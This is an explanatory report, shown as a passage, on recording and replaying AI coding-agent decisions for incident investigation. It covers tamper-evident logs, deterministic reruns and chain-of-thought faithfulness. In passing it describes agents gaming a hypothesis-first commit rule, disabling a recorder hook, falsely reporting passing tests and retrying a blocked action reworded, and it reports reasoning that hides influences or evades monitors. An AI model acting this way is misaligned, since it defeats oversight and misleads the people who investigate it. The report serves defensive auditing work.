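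The agent may try any change in a working copy, but the system commits the change only if a hypothesis supporting it is already on record. Each hypothesis must include a prediction. The system then records a measurement from an actual run, never from the agent's description of one, and compares it with the prediction.

For the payment change, the agent might have had to write, "Without the limit, every payment will go through after a ten-minute outage, and no customer will pay twice." A simulated outage in which the provider's replies got lost would have refuted the prediction that no customer would pay twice. An agent that predicted only that every payment would go through would have passed, so the method depends on what the hypothesis covers.

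Meng and colleagues tried the approach on three autonomous research projects, in which agents trained a small language model, sped up a numerical simulation and tuned a simulated semiconductor device. In the second project, one change made the program faster, but the mechanism the agent had proposed could not explain the gain. An ordinary commit history would have shown a success, while the record kept under their rules also showed that the explanation had failed, which matters to anyone planning to build on it. Meng and colleagues draw only modest conclusions because the cases were small and each needed its own rules.

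The rule as printed would let an agent apply a change without a hypothesis, look at the effect, write a hypothesis that predicts it, and apply the change again. The system would then commit the change. A complete log would still contain the earlier trial, so an investigator could discover the order of events, but only by looking for it. Even when the agent did write the hypothesis first, the hypothesis shows only what the agent stated at the time, which may differ from what drove the choice.

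### A record of each permission

The record that Fatmi's Faramesh system writes for each proposed action is narrower. This "decision provenance record" has seven fields:

r = (seq, h_A, v_P, h_S, d, t, prev)

Here seq is the entry's position in the log, h_A is a hash of the proposed action, v_P is the policy version, h_S is a hash of the system's state, d is the decision, t is the time and prev is the hash of the previous entry. The system converts each action to a standard form before hashing it, so requests that differ only in field order get the same hash.

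For the payment change, d would be "permit", v_P would identify the merge policy, and h_A would identify the exact merge request. The record would be the same in histories A and B because it leaves out the model's context. It also leaves out what happened next. Fatmi states that the log shows what the system decided and in what order, but not whether other systems complied.

To re-evaluate the decision, someone must still have copies of the action, the policy and the state.

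### Chains, signatures and an outside log

A record that someone can edit undetected after an incident is weak evidence. The usual protection starts with a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Suppose the pipeline wrote three entries about the payment change. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
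|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model received the context with hash e2b0 | 0000 | 7a3e |
| 2 | The agent deleted the retry counter | 7a3e | c91b |
| 3 | The review agent approved the change | c91b | 40d8 |

The pipeline computes the hash 7a3e from everything in entry 1 and copies it into entry 2. It then computes the hash c91b from everything in entry 2, including the copied hash, and continues in the same way for later entries.

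Suppose history B is what happened, and the engineer who set up the context shortening wants to hide it. The engineer forges a context that includes the retry limit and goes through the log.

1. The engineer replaces e2b0 in entry 1 with the hash of the forged context. The hash of entry 1 changes from 7a3e to 15f2, but entry 2 still contains 7a3e, and the mismatch reveals the edit.
2. The engineer changes 7a3e to 15f2 in entry 2. That changes the hash of entry 2, which no longer matches the c91b in entry 3.
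3. The engineer corrects entry 3 as well. All three entries now agree, and the chain alone reveals nothing.

A digital signature can prevent this last step. The pipeline signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The engineer can't produce valid signatures for the altered entries unless they have the private key, in which case they can rewrite and re-sign everything.

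Signatures also don't reveal that an entry has been deleted from the end. If the engineer deletes entry 3, the first two still match and have valid signatures. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test of this. Its signed chain detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, time, tool or arguments, but it missed entries deleted from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

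An outside log closes that gap. The pipeline regularly sends its latest hash, here 40d8, to an organisation outside the company's control, which publishes it with the time. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash, and a shortened one would end in c91b. The organisation receives only the hash, so it never sees the code or customer data. If the pipeline sends a hash once an hour, someone with the key still has up to an hour to alter the newest entries.

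Whoever could rewrite the chain of records must not also be able to rewrite its published hash. *Mandato* (2026) uses qualified timestamps for this purpose, which come from providers that European law regulates. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its audit trails on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many parties hold copies of. Either method can work for a company that wants to prove to outsiders that its records have not been altered.

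Nian and colleagues grade the protection of records on four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. Only two of the existing approaches they compared offered any protection that would reveal tampering. Their top level doesn't explicitly require an outside log, so an auditor who finds signed records should also ask who else holds the latest hash.

None of these methods prevents damage. Fatmi distinguishes tamper evidence, which reveals an alteration, from tamper resistance, which stops one. A company that loses its whole log can use a published hash to show that a log once existed, but it can't recover the entries without a copy.

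Personal data complicates a hash chain because deleting a customer's name from entry 1 breaks every later link. The pipeline can avoid this by storing the text elsewhere and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete the text on request without breaking the chain, though the investigator loses that evidence. Jarmak adds that when data is missing, the record should show whether a policy removed it or the pipeline never captured it.

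### What an attested build shows

An investigator needs to know that the package customers run was built from the code in the archive. In the attack on the software company SolarWinds discovered in December 2020, intruders had planted a program on the company's build machines that inserted malicious code during the build. The company signed and shipped the result, while the stored source code looked clean.

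Build provenance is evidence of which source and which steps produced a package. In-toto is an open framework for recording and checking those steps. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one. Whoever carries out a step signs a statement containing the hashes of its input and output files. A program then checks that an authorized party signed each statement and that the files entering each step match those the previous step produced.

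Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) defines levels for how far a user can trust the record of how a package was built. This record, called a provenance statement, identifies the package by its hash and lists the build service, source and settings. Build level 1 requires that the statement exist. At level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs it. Level 3 also requires builds to be isolated so that they can't interfere with one another or access the signing key.

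Reproducible builds let others check a package without trusting whoever built it. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical package. Several parties can then rebuild the package and compare hashes. If independent parties had been able to do this with the SolarWinds product, their clean copies would not have matched the one the company shipped.

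The payment service could pass all of these checks even if removing its retry limit was a mistake, because they test only whether the package matches its source and went through the expected steps. In-toto would confirm that the review agent performed its step, if the plan names that agent. The SLSA statement would tie the package to the code change that removed the limit. Independent rebuilds would produce identical packages, all without the limit.

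Reproducible builds do not make the agent's own work reproducible, because they begin with finished source code. A model given the same specification twice may write two different programs, and the build would reproduce whichever one it received.

### The cost of recording

Aegis is a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against policies, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes signed, hash-chained records. Nian and colleagues report that, in a test of 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. At the median delay, a job of 200 tool calls would take about 1.7 seconds longer.

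False alarms may be a bigger problem than the delay. Aegis wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a job with 200 harmless calls would be stopped by mistake two or three times, and each stop could halt the job or need someone's attention. The harmless calls in the test were things like database queries and file reads. A coding agent also installs packages and runs shell commands, which may look more suspicious, so the rate in a real pipeline could differ. A pipeline that only records calls avoids these interruptions but gives up the protection of blocking.

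Most of the delay comes from checking requests, not from writing the record. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds to write an entry to a hash-chained log. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, most of it spent verifying signatures. Fatmi measured a median of 0.71 milliseconds for recording a decision. These systems do different work on different machines, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

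At roughly four bytes per token, the 200-call job described earlier would take about 80 megabytes of storage if the pipeline saved every full request, or 0.8 megabytes if it saved only the additions. For 10,000 such jobs, the totals would be 800 gigabytes and 8 gigabytes before compression. Most companies can afford to store even the larger amount.

Snapshots of a system's state can be much larger than its decision records. Faramesh's seven fields fit in a few hundred bytes, but one of them is a hash of the state, which was 64 kilobytes in Fatmi's standard test. His system handled 7,800 actions a minute, so saving a separate copy of the state for every action would take about half a gigabyte a minute, or 720 gigabytes a day. Saving a new copy only when the state changes would take far less space, and the hash would still identify the right copy.

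For systems that act at such rates, Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, allows sampling of the full records. His system can execute an action, deny it, or halt because it lacks the information to tell whether the agent has authority. The pipeline may keep a sample under three conditions:

- it logs every halt, with the reason code;
- it captures every change between executing and halting;
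- the samples it keeps are enough to reconstruct the basis of authority at any moment someone asks about.

The last condition is hard to meet. It can hold for thousands of identical requests under one unchanged permission, but it fails for decisions that differ from one another, as most design choices do. With identical requests, the records before and after establish what applied in between. The records before and after the retry change would not help establish what the agent had in its context when it deleted the counter.

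The first two conditions also leave out denials. In the example from Nian and colleagues, an agent rewrote a blocked email and tried again, and the auditor needed to see the denial. A coding pipeline would do better to keep every denial, approval and record of a code change, and to sample only routine actions such as repeated file reads.

### Who writes the record

Integrity protection shows that an entry has not changed since the pipeline wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If an agent writes "all tests pass" without running them, a hash chain will preserve that claim just as it would an accurate one, and a signature will make it look more official. Meng and colleagues note that questions about what an agent did, why, and whether it had the right to do it often have to be answered from a record that the agent itself largely produced.

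The remedy is to have as much of the record as possible written by the ordinary programs that send text to the model, carry out its tool calls and merge its changes. These programs handle the facts directly, so the one that sends the context can save it, and the one that runs the tests can save the exit status. If the agent writes that the tests passed, an investigator can then compare that claim with a result the agent didn't write. In *Mandato*, a proxy between the agent and its tools records each permission and refusal with the evidence for it.

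Recording decisions as they are made works only if the agent can't alter the recorder. A coding agent often has broad access to the machine it works on. The post-commit hook in the webhook example is a file in the project's local folder, and an agent that can run commands there may be able to edit or disable it. A recorder that runs in a separate process, with its own credentials and storage, is harder for the agent to alter. Fatmi similarly notes that running Faramesh inside the agent's program is faster but makes its guarantees depend on the integrity of the agent's machine.

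The recorder must also be on every route to an action. Faramesh is designed to ensure this by having tools reject any request that lacks a signed permit. In Fatmi's tests, none of 10,000 attempts to call a tool directly succeeded. However, his overall measure implies that even in normal operation, about 7 in 10,000 attempts led to an action without a valid permit. He attributes this to faults that the test program introduced on purpose and to malformed requests. One unrecorded route can hide the action that matters, so a team should test for such routes.

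Some results can't be determined from the pipeline's own records, such as whether a payment provider took the money when its reply was lost. For such actions, the best entry for the result field is a receipt from the other system, with an identifier that both systems keep.

The surrounding system can record the text a model receives and produces, but it can't observe which options the model weighed or why it preferred one. In the record for the retry change, the entry about raising the limit to ten would therefore remain the agent's own account, however well the pipeline protected it. The pipeline should label the entry as such and store it with the exact context the model was given, so that an investigator can at least check whether the reasons refer to anything in that context.

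## Running a past decision again

If the pipeline stored the exact context behind the payment change, an investigator can replay that step, which means running or re-evaluating it from its recorded inputs. Replay can refer to three operations, which produce different kinds of evidence.

| Operation | What goes in | What comes out | Which question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | Recorded model outputs, tool results and other events | The pipeline's state at any past step | What the pipeline did, on what information and, with the stored rules, on whose authority |
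| Rerun | The recorded context, sent to the same model again | A fresh output, which may differ from the original | On what information, as a check on the record; also how typical the choice was |
| Counterfactual replay | The recorded context with one thing changed | Fresh outputs to compare with reruns of the unchanged context | Why, in the limited sense of whether the changed input affects the choice |

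### Playing back the record

During playback, an ordinary program goes through the recorded events in order. Wherever the original run called a model, read a clock, drew a random number or waited for an outside service, the program uses the recorded result instead. For the payment change, the investigator could stop just before the agent wrote its edit and see the files at that point and the text the pipeline was about to send.

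The check that permitted the merge was an ordinary program too. Given stored copies of the request, the policy and the system's state, it should return the same answer it gave originally, so rerunning it can also confirm which rule allowed the change.

The program that controls the pipeline has to behave as it did in the original run. Jarmak warns that an unrecorded clock read or random branch in the control code can make the replay diverge from that run. Code updates can do the same, so the pipeline has to record which version of its software each run used. Long runs may contain thousands of events, and saved snapshots let the investigator avoid processing all of them. A program that cannot interpret an old snapshot should reject it, since loading only part of it would create a state that never existed.

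Playback always produces the recorded choice because it copies that choice from the record. Someone has to run the model again to find out whether it would make the same choice.

### Why the same context can give a different output

Running a language model again on the same input can produce different output, partly because of sampling. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the server always takes the most likely token. At higher temperatures, a seed, a number that fixes the random draws, can make output repeatable.

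Customers can't always use these settings. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default.

Outputs can vary even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed in September 2025. Part of the cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real models keep more digits, but they add many numbers for each token, so the order of addition can still affect the result.

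Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose parallel parts finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab found that this is not the main reason a model can give different outputs for the same input, though it was a common explanation. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time.

The order of additions changes because servers process several users' requests together in a batch. The software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches, because the fastest method depends on the batch size. If a customer sends the same request twice, it will usually be batched with a different number of other requests each time. The rounding then differs slightly, and if two tokens are almost equally likely, the most likely one can change.

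To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked the open-weight model Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab switched to calculations that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

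Most such differences are in wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a smaller Qwen model 1,319 school-level maths problems under three levels of server load, also at temperature zero. Changing the load changed the text of the solution for 790 problems, but the final answer for only 33, or 2.5% of the total. These problems were short and self-contained. In a long agent run, a changed word can lead to a different tool call, and every later step then starts from a different context.

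### Repeatable output and its price

vLLM and SGLang, two open-source programs for serving models, now have modes that remove the effect of batch size. The documentation for vLLM, *Batch Invariance*, still describes its mode as beta and lists the models it has been tested on, all of them with downloadable weights. In SGLang, the mode is off by default. Both programs accept a seed, so output can be repeatable at temperatures above zero as well.

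LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a test with 50 trials. One set of prompts produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, while every set produced only one output in deterministic mode. LMSYS recommends deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility because it is slower.

Other researchers have looked for methods with less overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) lets the server generate tokens quickly, recalculates them in a fixed order and goes back wherever the results differ. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast calculations and pads each batch so that its shape stays the same. Xin and colleagues' system also keeps the fast calculations but stops the server from switching between them as the batch changes.

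| Source | Test | Cost compared with normal serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | vLLM with fixed-order calculations, small model, one GPU | 42 seconds instead of 26 |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode, small model, one GPU | 34% slower on average |
| *LLM-42* | One request that needs repeatable output joins a batch of ten that don't | 56% lower throughput for the whole batch |
| *CoRun* | Fixed-order calculations throughout a serving system | Up to 74% lower throughput |
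| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two larger models, four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | Their own system with the same models | 1.04 to 1.17 times the time per token |

The tests used different models, hardware and loads, so their figures can't be used for a ranking. The highest multiples also came from runs where the request queue kept growing. Still, if others can reproduce the figures from Xin and colleagues, speed will no longer be a strong reason to avoid repeatable output.

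A rerun can differ from the original run in more than batch size. An agent sends a growing conversation, and the server often reuses its calculations from earlier calls. When an investigator submits the stored context months later, the server has to process all of it from the start. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether such differences change the numbers from which the server picks each token. Three of the four deterministic set-ups of vLLM and SGLang passed every test with Llama3.1-8B, but all four showed mismatches with Gemma3-4B, including when the server reused earlier calculations. Their own server, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, although it was slower than the normal modes of vLLM and SGLang.

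A pipeline benefits fully from deterministic serving only if it uses it from the beginning. If someone turns it on after an incident, the reruns will match one another but may not match the original, which used different arithmetic. Xin and colleagues add that outputs match only when the model, deployment and settings are the same.

If those conditions hold, a rerun can test whether the record is genuine. Suppose the engineer in the earlier example had replaced the stored context with a forged one that included the retry limit. An investigator could run the forged context with the original seed. If the output differed from the recorded code change, that context and seed could not both be genuine. A match would be weaker evidence, because different contexts can produce the same output.

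Most companies that use a model through an API can't arrange any of this themselves, because the provider runs the server. They can still rerun the context many times and count how often the model makes a certain choice.

### When the model or its surroundings have changed

The model may no longer be available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests sent to the model after its retirement date fail. Claude Opus 4.1 has the date 5 August 2025 in its identifier. Anthropic announced its retirement on 5 June 2026 and withdrew it from its own platforms two months later. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so a model may stay available longer there.

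In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic attributes these retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available. The company has promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as it exists, and it hopes to offer past models again at some point. Until then, an outside investigator can't rerun a decision on a retired model without Anthropic's help. Investigators can also be unable to query a model for reasons other than retirement, as happened with one agent incident in 2026.

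Running the context on a newer model does not test the model that made the original decision. Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 4.8 as the replacement for Opus 4.1, but a rerun on Opus 4.8 shows how Opus 4.8 behaves, even if it also removes the retry limit. The old request may not run on the new model either. If it set the temperature to zero, it would produce an error, and someone would have to edit it first.

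A company that uses an open-weight model can avoid this by keeping the weights and the serving software. Customers of a hosted model can use the notice period to rerun decisions that are already in dispute, but that won't help with a mistake that nobody has discovered yet.

The agent's tools and the services it relied on may have changed as well. The investigator can reuse recorded tool results as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. If it opens a different file, the investigator can take the old version from the project's history. If it searches the web for something new, there is no recorded result to use, and a search run today may return pages written after the incident.

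In history B, the agent could have reopened the specification and found the retry limit again, so a rerun in which the agent can't open files would probably overstate how often it removes the limit.

Some actions must not be repeated. Jarmak separates work that can be repeated, such as searching text or compiling a program, from actions with outside effects, such as opening a pull request or deploying a new version. A pipeline that resumes after a crash can avoid repeating such actions if each request carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeat and return its earlier response. The pipeline reuses the key when it retries a request and creates a new one for new work.

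Idempotency keys don't solve the problem for counterfactual replay. If a changed agent sends a different payment request, the provider may return its response to the original request if the key is reused, or charge the customer if the key is new. The rerun therefore needs an isolated copy of the system, with imitations of outside services like the ones StrongDM built. The imitations also have to reproduce the relevant fault, because a simulated payment provider whose replies always arrive would never trigger the retries that caused the duplicate charges.

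The investigator can often stop the rerun before the agent acts. For example, the agent's proposed code change is enough to show whether it would remove the retry limit.

### Changing one line

Suppose the pipeline did store the context of the payment change, and the line allowing at most three retries is missing from that context. The investigator then knows that history B occurred, but still can't tell whether the missing line mattered, because an agent that had seen the limit might have removed it anyway.

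Jarmak describes how a system can replay a run from a changed step. To change an input or a decision at step 17, for example, the system keeps everything up to step 16 and reruns only what depends on the change. A program can use the references between events to identify which later results are no longer valid. The new events go on a separate branch, with a reference to the event they replace, because overwriting the originals would mix events from two different runs in one record. Jarmak cites a working system that can fork runs this way.

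For the retry limit, the test could go like this.

1. Before running anything, the investigator defines what counts as removing the limit. Deleting the counter would count, and so would setting it to a million.
2. The model receives the stored context 20 times, with new random draws each time.
3. The investigator puts the missing line back where it stood before compaction, leaves everything else alone, and runs that version 20 times.
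4. A program or a person who doesn't know which version produced each code change counts the removals.

On a deterministic server, 20 reruns with the same seed would all give the same output, so they would amount to one observation.

The results below are invented for illustration.

| Context | Reruns that remove the limit | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened, as stored | 17 of 20 | 85% | About 64% to 95% |
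| Same context with the line restored | 2 of 20 | 10% | About 3% to 30% |

The interval expresses how uncertain a rate is when it comes from only 20 reruns. If p is the observed rate, n the number of reruns and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 17 of 20, this gives a centre of about 79% and a margin of 15 percentage points either way.

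The two intervals don't overlap. If the line made no difference, a split at least this lopsided in the same direction would occur by chance about twice in a million tests, according to Fisher's exact test.

These figures would be evidence that, for this model and this context, the missing line changes how often the agent removes the limit. The company would have good reason to change how the pipeline shortens contexts. That change wouldn't be enough, though, because the agent still removed the limit in two of the 20 reruns that included the line. A separate check before merging would still be worthwhile.

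The figures would not prove that the missing line caused this removal. The original run happened once, without the line, and nobody can observe how it would have gone with the line. The agent might have removed the limit even if the line had been there.

The two rates put an upper bound on that possibility. Suppose the true rates are exactly 85% without the line and 10% with it, and the reruns resemble the original in every way that matters. Then at most 10 runs in 100 would remove the limit both with and without the line. So of the 85 that remove it without the line, at most 10, or about 12%, would also have removed it with the line. At the least favourable ends of the two intervals, 64% and 30%, the bound rises to 47%. The missing line probably made the difference, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the two rates differ.

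The test also doesn't show which feature of the restored line had the effect. Any sentence about retries might have made the agent more careful, and any added text might have shifted its output a little. The investigator could try a line of similar length about something unrelated, then one that mentions retries without setting a limit. If removals stayed common with both lines, the limit itself would be the likelier explanation.

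Other changes might also have prevented the error, such as a more precise request or a test that simulated a long outage. An investigator could try them all, and automated searches for a faulty step do this across whole runs. But the more changes someone tries, the more will appear to matter by chance. Among 100 lines with no effect, a test with a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about five.

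Replay is also a poor substitute for a missing context. Suppose the pipeline had not stored the context, and the investigator rebuilt both versions from the transcript and obtained the same rates. The agent would be 8.5 times as likely to remove the limit without the line as with it, but the probability of history B would also depend on how often compaction drops the line. If compaction drops it in only 100 of every 1,000 such runs, those 100 runs would produce 85 removals, and the 900 runs that kept the line would produce 90. Given only that the agent removed the limit, the two histories would then be about equally likely.

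## What a model's written reasoning can prove

Replay can show how often the missing retry line changes what the agent does, but not what happened in the one run that reached customers. The transcript of that run may contain more direct evidence. Just before deleting the counter, the agent may have written, "Three attempts won't cover a ten-minute outage, so the limit has to go." Researchers call the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts its chain of thought. Here, it appears to explain why the agent made its choice.

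### How a model produces its reasoning

A model writes its reasoning and its answers the same way, one token at a time. *What is reasoning* explains that the model learns in training to keep the two apart. It emits a marker that opens a separate channel and does its scratch work there.

Because the model reads back what it has written, the reasoning can shape the answer, but nothing guarantees that it does. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output. Training that rewards only correct answers doesn't test for faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which such training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points while accuracy held steady.

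*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test.

| Failure | What happens | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Justification after the fact | The model has in effect settled on its answer, and the text makes a case for it | Add a cue that changes the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it |
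| Scaffolding | The model needs to write something to reach the answer, but the words don't describe the computation | Cut or corrupt the reasoning and see whether performance falls as expected |
| Hidden content | The exact wording carries information that an ordinary reader can't see | Reword the text and see whether performance falls |

If the retry change was a case of justification after the fact, the agent would have deleted the counter whatever it wrote about outages.

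Several researchers have edited models' reasoning to test whether it affects the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, describes how Lanham and colleagues took reasoning from Claude models and cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. The answer's dependence on the text varied considerably from task to task. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which steps stopped influencing the answer about 70–85% of the way through the chain. In such a case, the confident summary at the end would be the least useful part for an investigator.

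If a model gives the same answer after its written reasoning is deleted, it could have reached that answer without the text, but the text may still have shaped the answer the first time. Similarly, someone may use paper to work out 12 × 12 even if they could do it in their head.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can look up a model's true reason and compare it with the stated one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this as the lack of a directly observable gold standard for faithfulness. Researchers work around this by introducing a known influence.

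1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, and it answers B.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to D, such as a remark that an expert favours D.
3. If the model now answers D, the hint probably changed its answer.
4. They check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers the hint changed

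If a hint changes 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the acknowledgment rate is 40%. The other 70 answers don't count because the hint had no visible effect on them.

In the best-known test of this kind, Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues added six types of hint to questions from two standard test sets, MMLU and GPQA. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* gives a lower range for the same study, 1–20%. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so greater length is not evidence of faithfulness. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned doing so less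 than 2% of the time.

Some of the reasoning was false as well as incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues recorded models writing "I don't see any hints in this question" while using a hint.

Both models are old now, but Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models from nine families. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the same six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 of them. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often, at 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, at 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its acknowledgement rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged some types of hint much less often than others, with rates of 35.5% for consistency hints and 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest an answer that the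 user or an expert supposedly favours.

These figures also depend on the scoring method. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers fell as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since Thinking Machines Lab showed that setting the temperature to zero, as Young did, doesn't make output repeatable.

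How often a model acknowledges one kind of influence may not predict how often it acknowledges another. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A coding agent's context contains specifications, error messages and old code rather than planted hints, so a rate measured on exam questions may not apply to it.

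### What developers report about current models

Monitorability is a looser property than faithfulness. Reasoning is monitorable if a reader can detect the behaviour they are looking for, even if the text omits much of what led to that behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though its reasoning remained legible and informative.

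Anthropic's recent system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, still show unfaithful reasoning, but Davies and Bearman note that the scores are improving in its more powerful models. They also found that no leading developer publishes a full set of tests covering all three failures. Because the developers use different tests, customers can't compare their results.

Even faithful reasoning is little use if nobody can follow it. Davies and Bearman point to models drifting from standard English, and to an OpenAI incident report that includes "plain-language interpretations" beside agents' original reasoning. They recommend rating legibility from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow). A company that uses this rating could find out that its archive is becoming unreadable before it needs to investigate anything.

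### Why unfaithful reasoning can still be informative

Von Arx and Deng of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, titled a 2025 post *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"*. On this view, as Young describes it, reasoning can be useful without perfectly mirroring the model's computation, as long as it correlates with the behaviour that matters.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) had predictor models guess how another model would behave, with and without that model's explanation of itself. The best explanations reduced the number of wrong guesses by about a third, and the weakest reduced it by 11%. So the explanations carry information about how a model decides, though most of the wrong guesses stayed wrong. The conclusion was the same when the predictors read reasoning traces instead.

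Written reasoning is strongest as evidence when the task is long. A single pass through a conventional network allows only a limited amount of computation, so a model that needs more has to write down intermediate results and build on them. Davies and Bearman cite a paper by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind, *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, whose title states its finding. An agent probably can't trace a payment failure through a dozen files without writing about them.

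This helps less with the retry limit. The whole job was long, but deleting a counter is a small choice that a model could make without writing anything about it. The reasoning is therefore better evidence of how the agent went about its task than of why it made a particular edit.

The range of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". Press reports attributed this to a new architecture, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that explanation. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until people can't follow a model's reasoning at all.

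### Mention and silence

Reasoning that mentions an influence is better evidence than reasoning that omits one. Suppose the payment agent's context also included a message from a sales manager who called failed payments unacceptable. Before reading the reasoning, the investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that the message influenced the choice.

Let p be that starting probability, a the chance that the reasoning mentions the message if it had an influence, and b the chance that it does so if it had none. If the reasoning doesn't mention the message, the probability that it had an influence is

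p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

If the reasoning does mention it, the probability is

pa ÷ [pa + (1 − p)b]

The table uses the two ends of Young's range for a and an invented 5% for b.

| Chance of a mention if the message had an influence | Probability of influence after a mention | Probability of influence after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 39.7% | 89% | 39% |
| 89.9% | 95% | 10% |

With either model, a mention of the message is strong evidence that it had an influence. With the less faithful model, the absence of a mention only lowers the probability of influence from 50% to 39%. With the more faithful one, it is meaningful evidence against influence, but the message would still have had an influence in one out of ten such cases. Nobody has measured *a* for this agent and this kind of message, so an investigator shouldn't use the absence of a mention to rule out influence.

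### Summaries and encrypted reasoning

All of this assumes that the investigator has the reasoning, which a company that uses a hosted model often lacks. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes opening the session logs that Claude Code saves to disk and finding a 600-character signature instead of the reasoning text.

The providers' documentation explains why. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Thinking* as of late November 2026, and the June 2026 versions of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*.

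| Provider | Readable text | What else the customer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary; newer models leave it out unless the customer asks for it | The full reasoning in encrypted form |
| OpenAI | A summary, only if the customer asks for it | A count of reasoning tokens and, on request, the reasoning in encrypted form |
| Google | An optional summary, which may be empty | An encrypted signature representing the model's internal reasoning state |

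Anthropic states that no display setting returns the raw reasoning. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. An archive from early 2025 may therefore contain more of the agent's reasoning than a more recent one.

Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold raw reasoning, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information absent from the final answer. They recommend giving qualified outsiders access, and developers have already shared raw reasoning with METR for a pilot risk assessment. Someone investigating duplicate payments at an online shop is unlikely to get the same access.

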